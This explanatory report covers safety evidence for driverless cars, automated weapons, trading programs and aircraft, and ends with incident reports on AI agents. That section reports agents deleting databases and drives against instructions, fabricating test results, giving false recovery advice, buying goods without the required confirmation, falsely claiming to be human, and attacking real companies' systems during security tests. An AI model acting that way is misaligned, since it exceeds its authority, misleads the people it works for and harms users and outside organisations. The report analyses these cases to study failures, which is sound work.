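Another dispute concerns empty cars. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be hurt. Across all companies, 28% of driverless cars' more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers'. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of that gap. Empty cars can't account for most of Waymo's overall advantage, however, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

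The human baseline also includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars, though the age of the cars seems to make little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. Teoh and colleagues caution that a lower crash rate than the human average does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

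Waymo's cars can also request information from a remote employee when a situation is hard to interpret, so their crash record reflects the performance of the software and the employees together. That record is the right measure for a passenger who wants to know the risk of a ride, but it is weaker evidence of how the software would perform if the employees were busy or wrong.

Finally, much of the evidence about Waymo comes from the company itself, which publishes its own mileage and writes its own crash descriptions. Jang used an AI model to sort such descriptions and found that its classifications tended to follow the company's account. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only seven of these cases. Human readers could make the same mistake. The insurance study is reassuring on this point because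 the people who file claims have no reason to favour Waymo.

### Whether the mileage supports a claim about deaths

Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that RAND calculated a test would need if no deaths occurred. But Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare rates of fatal crashes, and it does not report fatal crashes separately from those that cause serious injuries.

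In the data that Teoh and colleagues collected, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, a rate that would give about six in 271 million miles. At that rate, the chance of having no fatal crashes over 271 million miles would be about 0.25%, the chance of no more than one would be under 2%, and the chance of no more than three would be about 15%. Waymo's three crashes with serious injuries or deaths could therefore strongly support the claim that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers if none was fatal, but only weakly if all three were. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash up to the end of 2024.

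The estimate that human drivers would have had six fatal crashes is itself uncertain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars drive mostly on slow streets, human drivers would probably have had fewer than six on the same streets.

When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that the company would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human driver. The fleet has since grown so fast that it has already covered most of the 300 million miles in Koopman's calculation. But it drove those miles with many versions of Waymo's software, so the problem of updates during a test remains.

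### Other companies

No other driverless-taxi company has published a comparable record. In July 2026 Tesla reported no "notable incidents" in 380,000 miles without a supervisor. According to Live in the Future's *Tesla's Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents*, a human driver would have about a 35% chance of doing as well. Tesla would need nearly three times the distance for a perfect record to be meaningful evidence, and the result also depends on what Tesla counts as notable.

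Teoh and colleagues studied 41 police-reportable driverless crashes involving Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless service in October 2023. They could not calculate a crash rate because they lacked full mileage figures. They judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine of the 41 crashes (22%), compared with ten of 64 (16%) for Waymo's car. With so few crashes, this difference could easily be due to chance.

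Even counting driverless crashes across companies is difficult because companies record the driver differently. Waymo's reports to NHTSA list the driver type as "none", while Cruise's listed a remote operator. Jang found that of the 456 crashes marked "none" between 2021 and 2024, 455 were Waymo's.

### Mistakes that returned after a fix

In April 2026, Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure. The Washington Times (2026) took these counts from Waymo's filing with the regulator. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other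 freeway hazards.

NHTSA (2026) confirmed that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. The cars don't have to go to a garage for this kind of recall, because Waymo can send them all new software. It began sending the software on June 16, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, followed by three on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo had sent out another update to fix the problem on November 6, three days before the last three incidents.

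A day later, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on so that nobody can pass. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the repeated entries into construction zones an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and on November 19 filed two recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Together, the recalls appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

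Checking whether such a fix has worked takes time. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. If incidents came independently at that rate, the company would need 14 days without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 140 days to show that it had fallen to a tenth. The wait could be longer because the incidents tended to cluster, and a week without one could mean only that no car had met a confusing closure.

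Driverless taxis have also had trouble with school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some Waymo cars stopped correctly but set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop sign. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and recalled 3,067 cars the next month. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that Austin's school district recorded further violations after the update, and that NHTSA is investigating whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has had no citations for school-bus violations since March 2026.

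At least one violation happened partly because a remote helper in Michigan misidentified a school bus when responding to a query from the car, so remote help can add errors as well as prevent them.

For some faults, Waymo has narrowed its cars' operating domain, instead of improving the software, until it has a better remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the cars sometimes slowed for a flooded lane on faster roads but didn't stop. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it changed its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service. Its withdrawal from freeways is a larger example.

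### One fault, thousands of cars

When a carmaker recalls cars for a faulty part, often only some of them have the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on an earlier Waymo recall of 1,212 cars, estimated that 100% of them had the defect. All of them had run the same generation of software, so a defect in that software would be present in every car.

Running the same software on every car can change how failures are distributed without changing their average number. Suppose 100 cars encounter an unusual lane closure, and each has a 1% chance of misreading it. If the cars fail independently, about one will usually misread it. If they always fail together, all 100 will drive into about one closure in 100, and none will drive into the others. The average is one failure per closure in both cases. A company that has tested its cars at 50 closures would probably have seen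 some failures in the first case, but would have a 60% chance of having seen none in the second.

Real cars fall between these extremes, since they approach from different angles, in different traffic and sometimes with different hardware. Human drivers don't fail independently either, because they follow one another. But it would be surprising for seven human drivers in one region to drive between the cones of closed lanes on the same day unless the signs were very poor.

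In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company later said that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests arrived at about the same time that the helpers fell behind, and some cars sat in the road and added to the congestion.

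The software may have handled each junction sensibly, but thousands of requests for help depended on one group of people. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and the helpers can answer 300 requests an hour. On a normal day they receive only 100 an hour. If a power cut makes each car ask once an hour, they receive 1,000, and the queue grows by 700 every hour. Watching a single car, or the whole fleet on an ordinary day, would not reveal the problem. Perrow described this kind of accident, which arises from the interaction between parts of a system.

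Shared software also has an advantage, because one car's mistake can lead to a correction for every car, whereas human drivers learn mostly from their own mistakes. This helps only if the correction works, and an update that introduces a new fault reaches the whole fleet just as quickly.

### A good average with poor predictability

After the study by Teoh and colleagues came out, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, argued in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles rather than by "a single viral video". This is good advice about the average crash rate, because one strange incident is hardly any evidence that a fleet with a much lower injury rate than human drivers is dangerous overall. But a series of similar incidents is evidence about how the cars behave in a particular situation, which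 the average doesn't show.

Most of the repeated mistakes are not included in the average. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes in which something touched its car, so it excludes cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone or blocks a junction. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, notes that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

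Including such events might barely change the average. The filings and news reports describe 24 entries into closed ramps and lanes in 2026. If each had carried a 5% chance of injuring someone, they would have added about one injury crash to Waymo's 183, and the reduction would still round to 82%. But for a road worker behind the cones, a 5% chance of injury each time a car drove in would be a very high risk.

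The number of injury crashes across Waymo's fleet is therefore fairly predictable. If the software, streets and traffic stayed the same, the fleet would probably have about 145 to 220 injury crashes in its next 271 million miles. It is much harder to predict what a car will do in an unusual situation. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that a driver who has never seen a rolling roadblock will still usually slow down and stay behind the police car, although no ordinary traffic rule covers the situation. A Waymo car tried to overtake instead, which a passenger might not have guessed even knowing the fleet's exact crash rate.

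## Accident investigations of weapons, aircraft, cars and trading programs

Accident investigators reconstruct individual failures from recorded data, wreckage and interviews, sometimes to within a fraction of a second. Their reports explain how a failure happened, while a fleet's crash rate measures only how often its cars fail. The reports are also the best evidence of how a system's mistake gets past the people and backup systems meant to catch it.

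Several of the best-documented cases did not involve machine learning. According to the ICRC, existing weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves generally run on simple written rules. The trading program at the centre of the 2010 Flash Crash and the flight-control software behind two Boeing 737 MAX crashes also ran on such rules, and both followed them in conditions where that was the wrong thing to do.

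### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its computers classify whatever the radar detects and show the results as icons on a screen. The system also sends aircraft a coded signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer with its own code, according to MIT Technology Review.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The first was a British Tornado bomber. The second, ten days later, was a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White (Riggs, 2004, *Blue On Blue*). Patriot had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the other as a ballistic missile.

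The crews therefore believed they were looking at an incoming missile. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's transponder, the device that should have answered the coded signal. Aviation Week reported that Central Command found the Patriot crew had followed its rules and had fired in what the crew believed was self-defence.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, looked beyond the single transponder and found that the whole identification system had performed very poorly, that batteries had weak links to other radars, and that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic. The Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the operators' training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and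 some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

Testing had already revealed the main fault. The board says identification had failed in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem.

Patriot's rate of friendly fire depends on the denominator. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. The batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles in the same period, so two of their 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, the share would have been about 0.2%.

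Patriot's designers had prepared it for a war with heavy missile attacks, which leave no time to check each target. In the actual war, almost everything in the sky was friendly. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine incoming missiles did any damage, but it recommended giving operators more control.

### A selling program in a falling market

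On May 6, 2010, American share prices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

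Volume was high that afternoon without the large number of buyers that usually accompanies it. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Under the 9% rule, the program would respond to 27,000 contracts of volume by selling about 2,400 more, 12 times as many as the firms had absorbed. The program's own sales added to the volume, which made it sell faster.

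At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms' systems paused, as programmed, after prices moved sharply, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Many firms offered to buy less or withdrew. Some went back to trading by hand but couldn't keep up. With few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny, while others sold for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

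Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution on its own, but when many firms paused at once, they removed the buyers that everyone else was relying on. The exchange's five-second stop worked better, partly because it applied to every E-mini trader at the same time. The crash is close to what Perrow called a normal accident, since each part seems to have worked as designed.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, provides further evidence that the parts were working normally. It analysed every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before it. High-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same relationship to price changes during the crash as before it. On all four days, the combined net holdings of these firms and other short-term traders never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. Anyone who had studied the high-frequency programs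 on an ordinary day would have predicted their behaviour correctly but could still have failed to predict the crash.

Testing the selling program by itself probably wouldn't have revealed the danger either. Developers often test trading programs on recorded prices, which don't show how traders would react to new orders. But the company had made a similarly large sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, while this sale took about 20 minutes.

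The program was also only part of the cause. It sold about 35,000 contracts while prices were falling and the other 40,000 or so in the six minutes after the pause, when prices were rising quickly, so it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the crash. Its 9% rule was dangerous when the market was short of buyers but fairly harmless a few minutes later.

### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

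Boeing gave its 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS. If a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

On October 29, 2018, the sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain pulled it back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died in the crash.

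MCAS was simple enough that an engineer with its specification could have predicted its response to any sensor reading. It did what the specification required on both flights. However, it relied on a single sensor without checking the reading against another, so one faulty sensor was enough to activate it.

Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup, assuming they would recognise the movement of the tail as a familiar kind of fault and quickly switch off the motor that caused it. But the false reading also set off other warnings, including a shaking control column and messages that the speed and height readings disagreed. The Lion Air pilots' manual did not mention MCAS. The Ethiopian pilots knew about it from the first crash and switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down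 again.

Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots coped when MCAS activated by mistake. American investigators found that these tests had not included the faulty sensor reading, so the pilots had not faced the other warnings it triggers. Including that reading could have revealed the problem before the aircraft carried any passengers. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time they indicate a steep angle.

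### The pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an operator supervised from the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, recovered the software's records. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

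| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
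| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough for the car to stop. The software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Neither prediction allowed for a person walking across the road.

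The software recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second before responding. Uber had programmed this delay because the software often raised false alarms and could have braked hard unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. By then it couldn't, so the car sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually. It was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

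The changing labels may well have come from learned software, but they proved deadly because written rules discarded the woman's earlier positions, delayed the braking and ruled out braking just to soften an impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

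The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. The operator told the NTSB that neither of the phones in the car had been in use, but records showed that the operator's account was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where the phone was. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

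Carmakers still rely on people in this way. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two later crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords that were steering themselves hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. The drivers could take their hands off the wheel but were still responsible for watching the road.

Uber had little chance of discovering through ordinary testing how dangerous its software was. Its cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. If every trip was a full loop of 11.2 miles, they had driven 560,000 miles without killing anyone. By the 3/*p* rule, that record could support only a claim that the death rate was below one per 187,000 miles, which is about 500 times the rate for human drivers.

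A test designed around pedestrians would have been far more informative. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. Engineers could have sent a dummy with a bicycle across a test track at night and watched the label change. After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a very similar test on a standard Volvo of the same model. Using its own braking system, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

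### After the first impact in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi and drove away. The taxi braked hard but hit her too. It stopped, then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Engineers at Exponent, a firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a minor collision, the software normally moved the car out of traffic. It was no longer tracking the woman and could not recognise that she was under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

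Nobody was in the taxi, and it took only seconds to pull over, so remote staff had no realistic chance to stop it. A driverless car needs a rule for what to do after a collision, because waiting in a traffic lane is also dangerous. Testing would have revealed the fault only if somebody had thought to place a dummy under the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still after this kind of collision.

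### Why accident reports don't provide failure rates

An investigation can establish that a particular failure is possible. One well-recorded crash was enough to prove that Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions when it reclassified her. Uber's other Volvos were running the same system, so the finding applied to them too. Such a finding is often more useful than a crash rate to an engineer deciding what to fix.

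Accident reports are much weaker evidence of how dangerous a condition is, because investigators mostly study the cases that ended badly. To know the risk, they also need to know how common the condition is when nothing goes wrong:

chance of an accident with the condition = overall chance of an accident × (share of accidents with the condition ÷ share of all uses with the condition)

Crash reports alone do not show how much distraction raises the risk of a crash. Suppose investigators find that the operator was distracted in eight of ten test-car crashes. If operators are distracted on 80% of all trips, distracted trips are no more likely to end in a crash than attentive ones. If operators are distracted on only 20% of trips, distracted trips are 16 times as likely to end in a crash.

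Uber could have used its recordings to tell these cases apart, but it rarely checked them. The Tempe operator's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and caused no harm. It happened on the first loop of the route, on the same street as the crash and about 23 minutes earlier. If the drive had ended after that loop, investigators would have had no accident to report. Looking away was still dangerous, mainly because the car could make a mistake while the operator was distracted.

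Accident reports also make human supervisors look worse than they are. Somebody failed to step in before each of these accidents, but that would be true however good supervisors were, because when they succeed there is usually no accident to investigate. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault with a different crew, who switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. If the aircraft had not crashed the next day, few people would have heard of that flight.

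Comparing the number of accidents of each kind also doesn't show whether simple rules are more dangerous than learned software. Three of these five cases involved only simple rules, but very little learned software controlled anything dangerous in 2003 and 2010, and these cases became famous because they were deadly or spectacular. The cases do show that replacing learned software with written rules would not be enough to make a system safe.

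### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. An investigator starts with the accident and works back through the decisions that led to it, so the warnings that mattered stand out. The people who made those decisions had many other warnings to consider. The failures of Patriot's identification system in exercises now look like an obvious reason to act. Judging the Army fairly would require knowing how many other weaknesses the exercises revealed, and how many of those never hurt anyone.

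The cause that investigators identify also depends on how far back they look. Central Command looked no further than the Tornado's transponder, while the Defense Science Board also considered communications, training and the design of the whole system. The board admitted that there was often too little data to determine exactly what had gone wrong. In the Tempe case, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's own actions as contributing factors. Williams and Yampolskiy prefer to examine the system properties that make accidents likely instead of looking for one root cause.

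Even the list of causes can change years later. In April 2015, nearly five years after the Flash Crash, American regulators alleged for the first time that market manipulation had played a role, according to Fortune (2015). They accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, of trying to push down the price of E-minis by placing large sell orders that he did not intend to complete. Sarao admitted this the following year. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) says that his program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash and that its orders made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders waiting in the market.

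It is still unclear how much Sarao's program contributed. Its orders disappeared at 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest fall began, so they can't have been directly pushing the price down then, though they may have helped drive buyers away earlier. Sarao's admission was also part of a legal settlement, which makes it weaker evidence than transaction records. Researchers have also disputed the selling program's role. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a claim by Nanex, a market-data company, that the program only waited for buyers to accept its price and never sold at whatever price was available. Another study found that about half of its orders did sell at the available price.

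Hindsight also affects tests of the remedy. After the Tempe crash, Uber rewrote its software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks, and to brake without the one-second delay. In a simulation of the same crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the faults the NTSB had identified, but much weaker evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual situation, because the engineers already knew what the test would be.

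Volvo ran a somewhat more demanding test when it simulated how its own braking system would have responded. It varied the woman's speed and direction in 20 ways, and the simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and the simulation covered only one kind of accident. A fairer test of any repair would use situations the engineers had not seen when they made it.

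## Incident reports on software agents

When a software agent deletes a database or buys something its user didn't want, usually no equivalent of the NTSB investigates why. Most of the information comes from users, journalists and developers, who may each prefer to stress a different cause. Often several causes combine, as when the model makes a mistake, the set-up lets that mistake affect something valuable, and no safeguard stops it.

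### A deleted database and a carton of eggs

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze and repeated several times that nothing was to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, according to the *Replit* page of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports about AI failures. It also fabricated data and test results. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. However, Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

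The model made at least two errors, breaking an instruction and giving wrong advice about recovery. The wrong advice could have done more damage, since a user who trusted it might have given up on the data. The set-up was also at fault, because an agent meant for development work could change the database that real users depended on. Nothing in the software seems to have enforced the freeze, which was only a request in ordinary language.

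Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced three remedies that do not depend on the model following instructions more reliably: automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a "planning-only" mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code.

The Stack was more sceptical of Lemkin's complaint and quoted Replit's documentation, which explains that a rollback also reverses database changes. A user who had read it would have had reason to doubt the agent's advice. But the main objection still stands. Lemkin asked how anyone could use the tool for live work if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

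Replit's remedies applied only to its own product, and the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists later reports of the same kind about other agents. Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly deleted a course platform's database along with its snapshots, Google's Antigravity wiped a user's entire drive while clearing a project's temporary files, and an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted most of the files in a founder's home directory. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists another case, in which an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta despite commands to stop. Nobody has independently investigated most of these reports, but they involve models from several developers, so the problem is probably not limited to one product.

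In early 2025, Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, bought eggs when its user had asked it only to find them. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, had given it an address and logins for grocery services and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* page puts the bill at $31.43.

Fowler wanted a price comparison, though the mention of delivery and the address left some room for misreading. OpenAI's launch announcement, quoted by Futurism, said that Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order. OpenAI told the Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was also examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies that this was not the only case. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better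 detection of ambiguous requests.

The safeguard probably failed because it depended on the same model that had made the mistake. According to OpenAI, Operator hands control back to the user when it gets stuck. But an agent that has misread a request isn't stuck, so this wouldn't make it stop. A payment page that only the user could submit would have worked no matter how badly Operator misread the request.

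### An AI shopkeeper

Project Vend was a deliberate trial, so its records include everyday failures as well as dramatic ones. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Staff talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

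Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase, with shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Newer models with better tools ran the shops. For example, the shopkeeper could now always see what it had paid for an item, and it had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts these compulsory checks among the most effective changes.

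The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because the tools and instructions changed as well. The customers, Anthropic's staff, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so the shopkeeper faced less of the behaviour that had cost it money in the first phase.

Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second agent whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Although the manager denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the manager. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, which is the danger that Pan and colleagues describe in systems of similar agents.

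People had to step in during each of the following incidents. Neither agent objected when an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, a type of deal that American law has banned since 1958. The shopkeeper agent tried to hire a person who reported shoplifting as a guard for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum. It also accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted, and announced that a member of staff was now the chief executive.

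Anthropic's explanation is that training had made the models so eager to help that they did business like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, so a company that did might get better results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports, much as Anthropic does, that the shop had become profitable but that legal errors and manipulation were still serious obstacles. Profits from honest customers are weak evidence of how the shop would do with dishonest ones.

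### Security tests that reached real organisations

In one common type of cybersecurity test, a model gets a fictional scenario, a target computer and a secret to retrieve from it. The model is supposed to break in, so testers usually switch off the safeguards that would stop a released model from trying, and rely on isolating the test instead. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that models in security tests had gained access to real organisations' systems.

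Anthropic gives the most detailed account in a September assessment. It covers four incidents involving four models and seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours. The testers had told every model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the internet connection open. The instructions also did not state which systems the models were allowed to attack.

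The models made different mistakes. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Its actions affected 15 outside systems and gave it access to a security company's database. To test how much the supposed simulation mattered, Anthropic restarted the model from points partway through the run with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

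Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the work that had led up to it. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the evidence came from a real system, which suggests that it was not especially hard to interpret. Something about being in the middle of the task seems to have made the model discount the evidence.

An internal research model spent a long time checking whether its internet connection was real and concluded that it was connected to a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised its mistake and stopped at once. It may have stopped by chance, because it continued in most of the reruns.

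Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that a company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Its mistake was about what it was permitted to do, so stronger evidence that the company was real would not have helped.

Anthropic had not yet studied the fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the same depth. It found no sign in any of the incidents that the models had pursued goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

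The assessment revised Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026). Anthropic then considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the targets were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' own statements. The same caution applies to any incident report that relies on an agent's explanation of its behaviour. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

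### How much of the blame belongs to the set-up

Meta confirmed in August that its Muse Spark model had exploited a weakness in another company's system. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini models had accessed three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) attributes this to human error, since Irregular had left the internet connection open and given the fictional company in its test a real company's name.

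Google said that "the model acted appropriately", because Gemini took no information, apparently after detecting that it had reached the wrong systems. Stopping was better than continuing, but Gemini detected the error only after it had gained access. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticises Google for keeping the incident quiet for months.

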